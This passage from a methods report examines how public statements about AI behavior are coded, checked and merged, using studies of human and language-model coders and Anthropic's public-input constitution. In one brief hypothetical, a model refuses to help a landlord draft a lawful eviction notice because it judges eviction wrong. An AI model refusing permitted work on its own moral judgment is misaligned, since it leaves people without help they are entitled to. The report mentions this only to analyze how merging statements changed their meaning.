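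Training can also spread a misreading. Pew tested 13 additional coders for the democracy survey on answers that the codebook's developers had already agreed how to code. Anyone who scored below 0.7 practiced on more answers before starting. This is a sensible way to make coders consistent, but it teaches them any mistakes the developers share. Pew had a better chance of finding such mistakes in its work with translators, because researchers looked for systematic misunderstandings within each combination of language and country and added guidance where they found them. A public-input project could do something similar by recruiting coders from different backgrounds and comparing the groups' results. Software may not provide an independent check, since *On the Automatic Coding of Text Answers to Open-ended Questions in Surveys* found that human and automated coders make similar mistakes.

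### Settling disagreements

When coders disagree, ANES recommends that the original coders explain their reasons to each other and settle on a code they both consider accurate. The researchers in Anthropic's project also used discussion when merging statements. Discussion can uncover a misunderstanding, but a coder may also win by being more senior or persistent. In Pew's 2020 study, the primary coder's code stood unless both of the other coders disagreed with it, in which case the answer was reviewed.

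An expert can also settle disagreements between coders. He and Schonlau compared several methods using 1,758 answers about what a patient should do when a clinic cannot offer an appointment in time. They added simulated coding mistakes and trained software on the results. When two people had coded every answer, the software was most accurate if an expert had settled their disagreements. But if an expert costs ten times as much as an ordinary coder and coders make random mistakes on 10 percent of answers, a budget that covers 1,000 answers coded once covers only about 260 coded twice with an expert settling disagreements. With a fixed budget, coding each answer once worked better unless coders were wrong on more than about 35 to 45 percent of answers.

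That result concerns training software, which can learn from a large set of examples even if some are wrong. It is weaker support for single coding when the codes determine which public values are kept. A project with only one coder also cannot estimate how often that person is wrong. A reasonable compromise is to double-code a random sample to measure agreement, then double-code the remaining answers that look likely to be miscoded. He tested a similar approach, in which a statistical model predicted which answers coders were likely to get wrong and a second person coded those. This reduced mistakes without coding everything twice.

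ANES also recommends sending coders' questions to one person, who gives every coder the same reply at the same time. This stops coders from developing private rules, but it gives that person a great deal of influence over the result. Publishing the questions and replies with the codebook would let outsiders judge that influence. Before 2008, ANES did not release the original answers to the public, usually relied on a single coder and did not report reliability, so researchers used its data for years without being able to check the coding.

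### Facts and values

Much of this evidence concerns facts, such as a person's job or how they spent an afternoon. Pew's 2020 coders only had to decide whether an answer was a real response to the question. These tasks can be hard, but researchers can usually describe what a correct code would be. *Harder Than It Looks* (DeBell 2013) criticized two decades of ANES coding of political knowledge as neither reliable nor replicable. The remedy, which included formal rules, several independent coders and credit for partly correct answers, produced extremely reliable data, partly because coders can look up who holds an office.

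When a question is about values rather than facts, the participant is the authority on what the answer means. The sociologist Carl Roberts said at the ANES conference that researchers are the experts when they test factual knowledge, so they judge the respondent, but that the respondent is the expert when they ask for opinions. "AI should be respectful" could be a request for politeness, for equal treatment or for an AI that accepts people's decisions. If two coders both choose politeness, their agreement shows that they read the sentence the same way, but not that the participant meant politeness.

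The democracy survey is the closest of these studies to a public-input project, because it asked what people wanted to change. Its alpha was 0.70 after five rounds of development, compared with 0.85 for Pew's check on bogus answers. Opinions may be harder to code, but the democracy codebook also had many more categories and allowed several codes per answer, either of which could have lowered agreement. None of these studies coded public views about AI behavior, so a project has to measure its own reliability, separately for each value.

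Codes should also capture what participants meant, which high agreement doesn't guarantee. Krippendorff, the communication researcher who devised alpha, argued in a talk for ANES that survey statistics report people's words "as filtered, distorted, and generalized by the categories adopted by the analyst". A project could make its coders agree more often by replacing several subtle categories with one called "good behavior", but the result would be useless for writing principles. To better test whether the codes capture people's values, organizers could show a sample of participants how their answers were coded and ask whether the codes are right. If many participants who wrote about "safe" data said they had meant privacy, the organizers would discover a mistake that every coder had missed.

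## Coding answers with a language model

A language model can code answers much faster and more cheaply than people can. For *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?* (2026), Hudde and Taflinger paid about $1.70 to have Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 code 1,419 survey answers, which took less than ten minutes. At that price, a small organization can analyze a consultation that it could not have coded by hand. But every count then depends on how one system interprets the answers.

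### Two tasks and the choices they involve

A language model can code answers deductively, by applying a codebook that people have written, or inductively, by reading the answers and inventing the categories itself. Inventing categories affects the outcome more than applying them does, because how finely the categories divide the answers can change which value ranks first.

Models have also been worse at inventing codes than at applying a human codebook. Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, cite a study of interviews about medical education in which OpenAI's GPT-4o applied a human codebook with an average kappa of 0.71. When the older GPT-4 invented its own codes, only 31 percent matched human-created codes, and reviewers judged 42 percent unreasonable.

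Both tasks involve choices that readers of the results rarely see, most obviously which model to use. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gave three models identical prompts and found that they applied the same codes at significantly different rates. One model, Llama, applied two of the three codes to nearly every answer. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues had models from three companies code students' survey answers, and the models chose identical sets of codes in 58.9 percent of cases.

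Results also depend on the model's version and the date, because companies regularly update or withdraw their models, as *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) points out. A project that repeats its consultation two years later may find that the model it first used is no longer available. Even the same version can code the same answers differently. When Hudde and Taflinger ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 three times, any two runs agreed on 92 to 94 percent of answers.

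Organizers also choose how many answers to send the model at once. Mellon, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Do AIs know what the most important issue is?*, used batches of 25 because larger ones made some models less accurate. Hudde and Taflinger found that the model sometimes returned only 47 codes for a batch of 50 answers, and settled on batches of ten.

Whoever writes the prompt decides whether to include definitions and examples. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) found that one example per category greatly improved two small models' coding but made little difference to GPT-4o's. A prompt that works well with one model may therefore not suit another.

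### Applying a codebook

Mellon and colleagues reported some of the most encouraging early results. They gave six models answers to a British survey question about the most important issue facing the country and asked them to sort the answers into 50 categories. The best model, Claude 1.3, matched the original human coder on 93.9 percent of answers, compared with 94.7 percent for a second human coder.

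However, the 81,266 responses contained only 14,923 different texts. When the researchers counted each text once, Claude 1.3's accuracy fell to 81.0 percent and the second person's to 86.6 percent. Few people will describe how an AI should behave in exactly the same words, so the lower figures are a better guide for public input.

Von der Heyde and colleagues had less success with 5,072 German answers about why people take part in surveys. They used 22 categories and measured performance with macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the categories, weighting rare and common ones equally. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.71. Two human coders had agreed with a kappa of 0.91, so the answers were not especially ambiguous.

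The models did worst on catch-all categories. They scored about 0.9 on the three most common reasons, such as being interested in the surveys, but between 0.02 and 0.3 on "no reason", "other" and "other survey characteristics". Human coders put entries such as "???" under "no reason", whereas GPT-4o often returned no category for them. "Other" was one of the five most common categories in the human coding, but the models used it much less, which changed the survey's overall results as well as individual codes.

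The prompt may have contributed to this, because it told the models to "make your best guess, even if it is hard". In a public-input project, the same instruction could lead a model to code a vague request for an AI to "just be good" as support for safety or kindness. *NepPlural* (2026) found a similar problem in Nepali comments about migration. When models had to choose a category for every comment, they assigned categories to comments in which people saw none. Where both human coders had chosen a category, the models' choices were good. Letting the models abstain solved most of the problem, but they then wrongly abstained on about 5 to 16 percent of the comments that belonged in a category.

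Several differences between the British and German studies could explain the gap in their results. Mellon and colleagues mainly reported accuracy, which can be high if a model codes the common answers correctly, while macro F1 drops sharply if the model fails on a few categories. The British answers concerned national politics, which is well covered in models' training data, and Mellon and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a best case. Von der Heyde and colleagues suspect that their more specialized topic, and possibly the German language, made the task harder. Because the studies differ in all these ways at once, comparing them does not show how much each difference matters.

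Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the task, largely solved the problem in the German study. It raised GPT-4o's score to 0.87, and the share of answers in each category then matched the human coding. But the researchers trained the model on 4,048 hand-coded answers. A project with 1,000 participants would finish coding by hand long before it had that many examples.

Newer models do better without this training. Hudde and Taflinger asked young Americans whether they would date someone from the other political party, and why. They wrote a codebook with 15 codes and coded all the answers themselves as a benchmark for other coders. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with the benchmark at a kappa of 0.72, compared with 0.65 and 0.66 for two student assistants. The cheapest models from OpenAI and Mistral did worse than the students. Adding 200 hand-coded answers to the prompt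 helped nearly every model, especially on answers that the human coders had disagreed about.

*Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) reports a similar result for research papers sorted into 22 categories. Two people agreed on 65.9 percent of the papers, while a model's labels matched theirs on 67.0 to 81.8 percent. This suggests that a good current model applies a fixed codebook about as reliably as a trained assistant.

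In the study closest to public input, Marston and colleagues tested 46 models on 150 invented interviews in which refugees described needs that aid had not met. Several models were about as reliable as experienced human coders, but models varied in how well they recognized needs that people expressed indirectly or that fell outside the codebook. Organizers ask open questions largely to find requests they did not expect, and a model with a good average score can still miss those requests. Real interviews may also be harder to code, since Claude helped write these.

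Agreement figures also depend on how researchers developed the prompt. Pew Research Center used a model to check whether people had made a good-faith attempt to answer a question, and revised the prompt until agreement with human coders was satisfactory, ending at 89 percent. If a team keeps testing revisions on the same answers, the final prompt will probably suit those answers better than the rest. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Agreement Is Not Validity* by testing each revision on new material.

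### Inventing the categories

When a person and a model each invent categories, their labels will rarely match, so researchers cannot simply count how often they chose the same one. They can instead compare how each of them grouped the answers. The adjusted Rand index does this by looking at every possible pair of answers and checking whether the two coders put the pair together or apart. It is 1 if the groupings are identical and about 0 if they match no better than chance:

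index = (pairs together in both − pairs expected by chance) / (average pairs together − pairs expected by chance).

Suppose a person sorts 100 answers into honesty (40), privacy (30) and kindness (30). A model produces the same groups but splits honesty into "telling the truth" (20) and "admitting uncertainty" (20). The person's groups contain 1,650 pairs of answers. The model's contain 1,250, all of which the person also grouped together. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, chance would produce about 417 shared ones (1,650 × 1,250 / 4,950). The average of the two pair counts is 1,450, so the adjusted Rand index is (1,250 − 417) / (1,450 − 417), or about 0.81.

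Now suppose a second model keeps the person's three groups but wrongly puts seven of the honesty answers under kindness. The index is about 0.80, almost the same as for the first model, which made no mistakes. A middling score could therefore reflect a different level of detail, a misreading of the answers or both, and someone has to read the groups to find out.

Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis*, used this index to compare GPT-5.4 with human coders on 903 answers from a survey of European PhD students. The people and the model each invented short codes for the answers to six questions and then grouped the codes into broader themes. The average index was 0.61 for codes and 0.54 for themes, but it varied widely between questions:

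| Question | Answers | Codes | Themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make doctoral education more accessible | 266 | 0.44 | No human themes |
| How to improve students' finances | 199 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| What would most improve well-being | 173 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Barriers to mobility or recognition | 146 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Personal experience | 64 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Anything else | 55 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

These averages give every question equal weight, although the two questions with the most answers had the lowest scores for codes. Weighting by the number of answers lowers the averages to about 0.56 for codes and 0.48 for themes. The first three questions, which ask what should change, most resemble a question about how an AI should behave. Of these three, the two with human themes had the lowest scores for themes, and a project would probably base its principles on themes.

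Only one person coded each question, so it is unclear whether two people would have done any better. The researchers compare their results with a "human consistency" of 0.68, but that figure compares each person's codes with the same person's themes and does not measure agreement between different people. Someone who sensibly combined many narrow codes into a few broad themes would get a low score without being inconsistent.

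After finishing, the human coders reviewed the model's work. All of them said it reflected their own categories and that they would support using it on more data. That includes the person who coded the finances question, where the index for codes was 0.35. People can evidently find a set of categories reasonable even when it divides the answers quite differently from their own. Asking staff to approve a model's categories is therefore a weak check. It would be better to have them group some of the answers before they see the model's categories.

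Langer Research's *A Pilot Test of AI Coding of Open-Ended Survey Responses* was less favorable. The polling firm found that AI created poor categories and could not detect nuance or tell whether a comment was positive or negative. The pilot was small and is undated, so its findings may not hold for current models. Still, it is safer to have people write the codebook and the model only apply it, as Hudde and Taflinger did.

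### From coding mistakes to wrong conclusions

Even a fairly accurate model can lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 models to produce 13 million labels for 37 coding tasks from published research. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether the UK Conservative Party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than the Labour Party's. They ran each test once with human labels, which they treated as correct, and again with the models' labels. The best models' labels led to the wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time, and the smallest models' labels did so about half the time.

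The researchers also looked for what predicted these errors and found that the type of task mattered much more than the prompt. Their analysis could explain only about 15 percent of the total variation, and less than 1 percent of that explained part came from how detailed the prompt was and whether it included examples. The choice of prompt can still do harm, because a dishonest researcher choosing among the models and a handful of prompts could have found a false difference for 94 percent of the hypotheses where no real one existed.

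These findings apply more directly to comparing groups, such as whether older participants care more about privacy than younger ones, than to ranking values. A few miscoded answers can change whether a difference between groups is statistically significant, but a ranking changes only when the errors are larger than the gap between two values. If a model finds honesty in 40 percent of answers and accessibility in 4 percent, honesty almost certainly ranks higher. So the 31 percent figure does not mean that a third of public values would be ranked wrongly.

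The danger near a threshold does carry over. Baumann and colleagues found that wrong conclusions were most common when a result was close to the threshold for statistical significance. A public-input project has a similar threshold if it keeps only the ten most common values, or only those that at least 15 percent of people mention. If a model's coding puts privacy at 16 percent and the threshold is 15, the model's errors could easily decide whether privacy is included. The study also found that high agreement among human coders did not predict fewer wrong conclusions from the models, so organizers can't assume that a task is safe because people find it easy.

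The strongest model in that study was GPT-4o, so the risk may be lower now. Hudde and Taflinger used their coded answers to predict how people reacted to dating profiles that showed a different political allegiance. Their conclusions were nearly the same whether the codes came from the researchers, the students or any of the eight models. But they tested only one research question, and the difference between willing and unwilling people was large.

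### Why a second model is a weak check

When one model codes every answer, its tendencies affect all of them, and no other coder's tendencies offset them. This is the extreme case of the coder effects found in hand coding.

Collecting more answers does not correct a model's coding errors. With 81,000 answers, about as many as in Anthropic's interview study, the sampling margin of error on a share of 30 percent is only about 0.3 percentage points. That margin does not include coding error, so the published figure would look precise even if the model overstated the share by four points. Running the model again does not reliably reveal these errors either. In von der Heyde and colleagues' study, GPT-4o gave almost identical codes in both runs, including on the categories where it did badly.

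*Coding Text Answers to Open-ended Questions* (He and Schonlau, 2021) gave an early reason to doubt the value of checking one model's coding against a second model's. The study compared two human coders with two older kinds of text-sorting software on answers to three survey questions. Across groups of answers, the correlation between the two programs' error rates was 0.95 to 1.00, compared with 0.29 to 0.65 for the two people. The researchers concluded that a second automated coder would be redundant. Their method probably exaggerates the similarity between the programs, because they grouped the answers by the programs' own estimates of their chance of error. Both programs also relied on counting words, which language models do not.

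But language models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that in one large collection of test results, when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, at least about double the study's baseline rate. More accurate models had more errors in common, so the two best models may be particularly poor checks on each other.

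Cohn and colleagues found the same pattern in a coding task. They asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to identify why students had gone wrong in 100 excerpts from math lessons. The models agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.76 to 0.78, but with the human reference codes at only 0.52 to 0.60. The models tended to diagnose a misunderstanding of the underlying mathematics when people saw another cause or too little evidence to decide. Using a newer model at its maximum reasoning setting did not close the gap.

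The models could in principle have been right and the human coders wrong. The two coders had initially disagreed about 29 of the 100 excerpts, many of which the researchers had chosen because they were hard to classify. But agreement between the models cannot show that they were right, because they would agree just as often if they shared a misreading.

A second model is still useful for finding difficult answers. If two models disagree about whether "keep me safe" refers to privacy, a person should read the whole answer.

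### Correcting the count with a hand-coded sample

People's time is better spent hand-coding a random sample of the answers. This shows how often the model is wrong and in which direction, and lets organizers correct the total.

Suppose a model finds requests for honesty in 30 percent of 1,000 answers. Trained coders then read 200 randomly chosen answers without seeing the model's codes:

| | Coders: honesty | Coders: not honesty | Total |
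|---|---|---|---|
| **Model: honesty** | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| **Model: not honesty** | 7 | 133 | 140 |
| **Total** | 52 | 148 | 200 |

When the model says an answer is about honesty, it is right 75 percent of the time (45 of 60). When it says an answer is not, it has missed a request for honesty 5 percent of the time (7 of 140). Applying those rates to all 1,000 answers gives

corrected share = (0.30 × 0.75) + (0.70 × 0.05) = 0.26.

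The model overstated support for honesty by four percentage points because it wrongly counted 15 answers as support and missed only seven. Agreement statistics do not show this imbalance. By the usual standards the model did well, agreeing with the coders on 89 percent of the answers with a kappa of 0.73, about the same as the best model in Hudde and Taflinger's study.

In this example, the coders also found honesty in 26 percent of the sample, so the model makes the estimate more precise without changing it. The margin of error for the share among all 1,000 answers is about 3.7 percentage points after the correction, compared with 5.4 for the hand-coded sample alone. To get the same precision without the model, people would have to code about 350 answers instead of 200.

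The correction can also change a ranking. If the model found requests for privacy in 28 percent of answers but missed more than it wrongly added, the corrected figure might be 29 percent, which would put privacy ahead of honesty. But with margins of error of nearly four points, the two would be too close to rank.

The hand-coded sample has to be random. If organizers hand-code only the answers that look difficult, they will overestimate the model's error rates unless they adjust for how they chose them. They also need a separate error rate for each value. A value that appears in 4 percent of answers will turn up only about eight times in a sample of 200, which is too few for a reliable correction. Organizers need separate rates for each language and demographic group too, because a model that codes English answers well may miss more in Hindi, and a single correction would hide the difference.

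Baumann and colleagues tested two more elaborate corrections based on the same idea. Both reduced the number of false differences between groups but caused researchers to miss many more real ones. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no model led to the fewest wrong conclusions, although about 20 percent were still wrong. This is a good argument for coding everything by hand in a consultation with 1,000 short answers. A model with a corrected count makes more sense when there are tens of thousands of answers.

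A correction to the model's counts depends on the quality of the hand coding it uses. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) notes that researchers still have to justify the human codes they use as a reference. If the coders share a misreading, the corrected count will reproduce it.

The correction also adjusts only the total. In the example, about 75 of the 300 answers that the model filed under honesty do not belong there, and about 35 other answers that do belong were filed elsewhere. The correction cannot identify which answers were misfiled. Anyone who plans to write a principle about honesty from those 300 answers should have a person check them first.

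## Merging duplicate statements

Many of the 300 answers that a language model filed under honesty will still repeat one another after a person has checked them. Merging the repeats keeps a list of principles short but discards how often people raised each idea. The combined wording may also include a requirement that no participant wrote.

### What counts as a duplicate

The easiest duplicates to recognize are identical texts, such as a form letter thousands of people send to a government agency. Near-identical texts differ by a few words or by a sentence the sender added. Both are common in organized campaigns and rarer when people write on their own.

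People who write independently are more likely to put the same idea in different words. In Anthropic's project, Huang and colleagues merged the statements "AI should not have bias" and "The AI should be unbiased". It is hard to imagine a chatbot's answer that would satisfy one and not the other.

Deciding whether to merge statements is harder when one seems to contain another. The researchers dropped "The AI should be fair" because they thought "fair and impartial" covered it. But the longer statement adds impartiality, which a participant who wanted fairness may not have wanted. For example, if someone describes being bullied at work and asks for advice, a fair reply might take that person's side, while an impartial one would not take a side.

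A useful test for duplicates is whether an answer could satisfy one statement and violate the other. If so, merging them may change how the model behaves, even if a coder would put them in the same category.

### Finding the duplicates

Checking every pair of statements by hand is impractical. The 275 statements that passed moderation in Anthropic's project form 37,675 pairs, and all 1,127 submissions form 634,501. People can instead sort statements into themes and compare them within each theme, but they may miss duplicates sorted into different themes. Huang and colleagues had three people merge the statements separately, and the final list still has one principle about "a knowledge of boundaries" and another about "personal boundaries". Their merging table shows only the version the three agreed on. If projects published each person's version, outsiders could measure how much the versions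 differed, for example with the adjusted Rand index.

Software can find duplicates by comparing wording. Pew Research Center used a measure of textual similarity to find near-copies among millions of comments on US internet rules. One simple measure is the share of distinct words in two statements that appear in both. This works well for form letters but badly for short opinions. Huang and colleagues merged "AI should help the human as much as they possibly can" with "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible". These share 4 of 15 distinct words, a score of 0.27. Two of the project's seed statements have opposite meanings, with one putting the common good before individual rights and the other putting individual liberty before collective welfare. They share 7 of 19 distinct words, a score of 0.37. Any cut-off low enough to merge the first pair would also merge the second.

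Embeddings are less sensitive to the choice of words. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent the meaning of a text. Software compares two embeddings, a and b, by the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

The cosine similarity of two statements' embeddings is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, and analysts merge pairs that score above a cut-off, such as 0.85. This method can match "help as much as possible" with "be as helpful as possible". But embeddings represent a statement's topic as well as its position, so opposing statements about the same topic can still score high. There is also no natural cut-off, and a high one leaves paraphrases separate while a low one combines different ideas.

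Merging by similarity can also combine dissimilar statements through a chain of similar ones. "The AI should be kind" resembles "The AI should be kind, honest, and helpful", which resembles the statement about being as helpful as possible. Software that merges every linked pair would combine a request for kindness with a request for helpfulness.

A language model can judge whether two statements require the same thing, so it is less likely to confuse a statement with its opposite. However, its judgment depends on its instructions. It will probably merge far more statements if told to look for "the same theme" than if told to look for pairs where no answer could satisfy one without the other. It may also be inconsistent, matching A with B and B with C but not A with C. If the model also writes the merged statement, it may leave out a detail that mattered to someone. It is safer to have software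 suggest possible duplicates and a person decide on each one while looking at the original texts.

### When repetition is informative

Huang and colleagues gave two main reasons for merging. First, they did not know how training would handle a list much longer and more repetitive than Anthropic's. Second, they thought it would be unfair to give an idea extra weight when some participants may have submitted it only because Polis had not shown them someone else's version.

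The project's design supports the second reason. The instructions told participants they could add a rule if they thought a good one was missing. The average participant voted on fewer than 40 statements, or at most about 14 percent of the 275 that moderators eventually accepted, so many people could not have known that someone had already proposed their idea.

One argument against merging is that repetition may show how many people care about something. A vote records only agreement, and a person can agree with 30 statements but care strongly about three. Raising an idea unprompted is stronger evidence of concern. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have better preserved majority opinions, and they are unsure whether they made the right choice.

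The stronger argument depends on how organizers collect the answers. If participants answer alone, nobody leaves out an idea because someone else has already raised it. If 40 of them ask for honesty, then 40 people thought of it unprompted, and organizers should count those requests before merging them. On a platform like Polis, votes are a better measure of support, because people who see that their idea has already been posted have little reason to submit it again. On an open website, repeated statements may come from one person or an organized campaign.

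In Anthropic's project, the number of similar statements left after moderation was an especially poor measure of how much the public cared about an idea, because moderators had already removed statements they considered duplicates. Ten statements about objectivity reached the merging stage, but many more people may have submitted one. Leaving the ten unmerged would have given objectivity a weight that depended partly on how strict the moderators were. The rejected submissions would be better evidence of how many people raised the idea.

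The researchers also merged duplicates only in the public's list. They trained the comparison model on Anthropic's constitution, which still contained many repeated principles. Four of its 58 principles, or 6.9 percent, ask for the response least likely to seem harmful or offensive to people from non-Western or less industrialized societies. Merging them into one would have reduced that share to 1.8 percent. Repetition therefore gave extra weight to the company's concerns but not to the public's, so the two models differed partly because of how the researchers edited the lists.

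### How 72 statements became 34

An appendix to the paper lists the merged statements under 16 themes. Huang and colleagues do not give totals, so these figures come from counting the entries. The table has 71 source statements, but one row contains two misplaced statements where three others apparently belong. The corrected count is 72 statements, which the researchers merged into 34 principles. The other 41 of the constitution's 75 principles appear to come from one statement each. Without merging, the constitution would have had about 113 principles (41 + 72).

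| Theme | Before merging | After merging | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability, factuality and honesty | 13 | 8 | 11.5% | 10.7% |
| Objectivity or lack of bias | 10 | 4 | 8.8% | 5.3% |
| Human control over AI | 9 | 5 | 8.0% | 6.7% |
| Avoiding harms | 6 | 3 | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Accessibility for people with disabilities | 3 | 1 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Eleven other themes | 31 | 13 | 27.4% | 17.3% |
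| Statements that were not merged | 41 | 41 | 36.3% | 54.7% |
| **Total** | **113** | **75** | **100%** | **100%** |

If training draws principles evenly, each theme's share of the principles is also its share of the comparisons. Merging halved the share for disability access and reduced the share for objectivity by about 40 percent.

Merging most affected the statements that the researchers left unmerged, whose share of the list grew from 36 to 55 percent. Each became one of 75 principles instead of one of 113, which increased its weight by about half. The principles asking for the "least scary" response and the one with "the least jealousy towards humans" gained this weight because the researchers had found nothing similar to merge them with.

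The researchers also merged some themes more heavily than others. Honesty had 1.3 times as many statements as objectivity before merging and twice as many principles afterward. If they had reduced honesty at the same rate as objectivity, it would have had about five principles instead of eight. They may have had good reason not to, since admitting flaws is different from avoiding misinformation. But the final balance between the two themes depends on such judgments as well as on what people submitted.

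Stricter merging would have changed the balance much more. Keeping only one principle for each of the 16 themes would have left 57 principles in the list. Honesty and objectivity would each have made up 1.8 percent of the list, the same share as the principle about not being scary.

Huang and colleagues report that the public constitution focuses more on objectivity and impartiality than Anthropic's does. This is one of the project's main findings, and it is more convincing because merging duplicate statements reduced the list's emphasis on objectivity.

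### Tracing the merged statements

Of the 34 merged statements, 33 have a clear counterpart in the final constitution. The exception is "The AI should not lie". The closest principle is to choose the response that is "as truthful as possible", which may be a positive rewording of that statement or may come from a different one. If it came from a different one, the statement about lying disappeared between the table and the final list, and an unmerged constitution would have had 114 principles.

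Under the merged statement about diversity, the AI should accept all types of people, including people of different races, ages and religions. This statement has a counterpart in the constitution, but its sources are missing. The two source statements printed beside it are about asking users to clarify their questions. They are identical to the sources in the next row, "Clarification", where they clearly belong. The diversity statement is also labeled as a combination of three sources, but its row contains only two.

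This is probably a copying mistake, but nobody can use the table to check the merge. The project's published data may include the original statements, though a reader would have to guess which three the researchers combined.

### Merges that changed the meaning

Several statements lost part of their meaning when the researchers merged them:

| Original statement | Merged version | Change in meaning |
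|---|---|---|
| "The AI should never override the law" | The AI should be law abiding | A limit on the AI's authority became a duty to obey |
| "The AI should not wish to eradicate humans" | The AI should not act to threaten or eradicate humanity | A rule about wishes became a rule about actions |
| "AI should only be used as a tool for good" | An AI that aims for and contributes to human good | A rule about how people use AI became a rule about the AI |
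| "The ai should not hurt humans" | The AI should not encourage users to hurt themselves or others | A rule about the AI's own actions became a rule about encouraging users |
| "The AI should be kind" | The AI should be kind, honest, objective and helpful | A request for one quality became a request for four |

The first change could affect a model's answers. For example, it might refuse to help a landlord write a lawful eviction notice on the grounds that eviction is wrong. The model would have broken no law, so it would still be law-abiding. But someone who wanted an AI never to override the law might object that it had put its own judgment above the law.

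Other changes probably matter less. A separate principle against causing harm still covers most of "The ai should not hurt humans". A model judging two answers would also probably mark down one that expressed a wish to eradicate humanity, even though the merged statement mentions only actions.

Adding values to a principle also makes it harder to apply. If a principle includes both kindness and objectivity, and one answer is kinder while the other is more objective, the feedback model has to choose between them. Huang and colleagues wanted their principles to be similar in style to Anthropic's existing ones, which were denser and wordier than the public's statements, but they did not know whether the difference mattered.

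Participants never voted on the merged statements, which may have less support than the separate statements they combine. A statement with 85 percent support in both opinion groups was roughly at the researchers' cut-off. If they merged three such statements and a different 15 percent of people rejected each one, only 55 percent would support all three. The actual share is probably much higher, since someone who wants AI to be accessible to people with disabilities will usually also want it to be understanding of them. A second vote on the merged wording would show how much support it has.

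### Mass comment campaigns

US government agencies deal with duplicates on a far larger scale. When an agency proposes a regulation, it generally has to invite and consider public comments before making a final decision. Advocacy groups often ask supporters to send comments with the same or similar text. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat online traffic equally.

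The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how ten agencies handled duplicate comments. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2019) found that practices varied widely, even within the same agency. The Securities and Exchange Commission posted one example of each set of duplicates with the total number received. The Wage and Hour Division put almost 18,000 duplicates under one person's name, in ten attachments that readers would have to search one by one. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services listed more than 37,000 comments individually but attached the same person's letter to each, which left out any changes other senders had made.

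That last case resembles the "Diversity" row in Anthropic's table, because the public record contains the wrong original text in both. The Securities and Exchange Commission's method avoids this but can still hide what individual senders added. Its officials told GAO that they count and post a comment separately if it includes a distinct argument, so someone has to read the near-copies and decide which additions matter.

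The definition of a duplicate can affect which side appears to lose support. Pew Research Center's *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* (2017) looked for repeated text and found that the seven most common comments had each arrived more than 500,000 times. Six of the seven opposed net neutrality rules. Emprata's *FCC Restoring Internet Freedom Docket* instead looked for comments that listed the same postal and email address. It found that 82 percent of these duplicates supported keeping the rules, and that most of the duplicates used addresses from a service that generates fake email accounts. Broadband for America, an industry lobby group, funded Emprata's study, according to TechSpot. The two results are compatible because Pew counted repeated text and Emprata counted repeated addresses.

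Researchers have found little sign that mass campaigns directly change regulations. *Policy Influence*, a study of lobbying in US rulemaking, describes earlier work by Steven Balla and colleagues on 1,049 campaigns directed at 22 Environmental Protection Agency rules. The agency was more likely to refer to sophisticated comments than to form letters, and several kinds of policy change matched the sophisticated comments' requests more closely.

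*Policy Influence* criticizes that comparison because the same organization may send both. A lawyer at an environmental group can write a technical comment while colleagues collect signatures to show that the public supports it. The study therefore measured whether whole coalitions got what they wanted. It still found little evidence that public campaigns directly increased their success, but the effect is hard to isolate because groups may choose to run campaigns when they already expect to win or lose. Members of Congress were more likely to get involved when there was a campaign, and coalitions with more congressional support did better. But those members disproportionately sided with business-led coalitions, which did not run most of the campaigns.

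Agencies have a legal reason to give repetition little weight. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has said that a rough count of comments for and against a rule may indicate public interest, but that it must base its decisions on facts and the law. An AI developer asking about values has no such restriction and wants to learn, among other things, how many people hold a view. The evidence on agencies is therefore a poor reason for developers to ignore repetition.

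Campaigns are still a poor substitute for a survey, because participants select themselves and some comments are submitted in other people's names. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2021) surveyed people whose email addresses appeared on comments to ten agencies. Depending on the agency, between 5 and 30 percent said they had not made the comment. A recruited sample like the one in Anthropic's project makes such impersonation less likely.

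### Keeping the count

In 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedures, published advice on mass comments. According to Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments*, the Conference recommended that agencies welcome a single comment with many signatures in place of many copies. It also suggested posting one example of each set of identical comments, or only the content that differs. Agencies that do this should still count every copy in the total they report.

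The Conference did not decide how much influence the copies should have. *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021), a Regulatory Review article by one of the Conference's attorneys, describes a disagreement among the people consulted. Some wanted agencies to discourage mass campaigns because rulemaking is not a popular vote. Others thought campaigns could reveal public values or help agencies predict whether people would comply with a rule.

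A public-input project can also merge the wording of duplicate statements while keeping a record of their support. For disability access, it could keep one principle but record the three source statements, how many people submitted the idea and the votes on each version. The number of people matters more than the number of submissions, since one participant can submit several versions. The record should also list anything the merged wording leaves out.

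The project would then have to decide separately how much weight the principle gets in training. Huang and colleagues mention that a project could keep every statement and use a measure of its support to set how often it is sampled in training. A project could weight a merged list the same way, so that removing repeated wording would not automatically reduce the weight of the idea.

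## Clustering statements and participants

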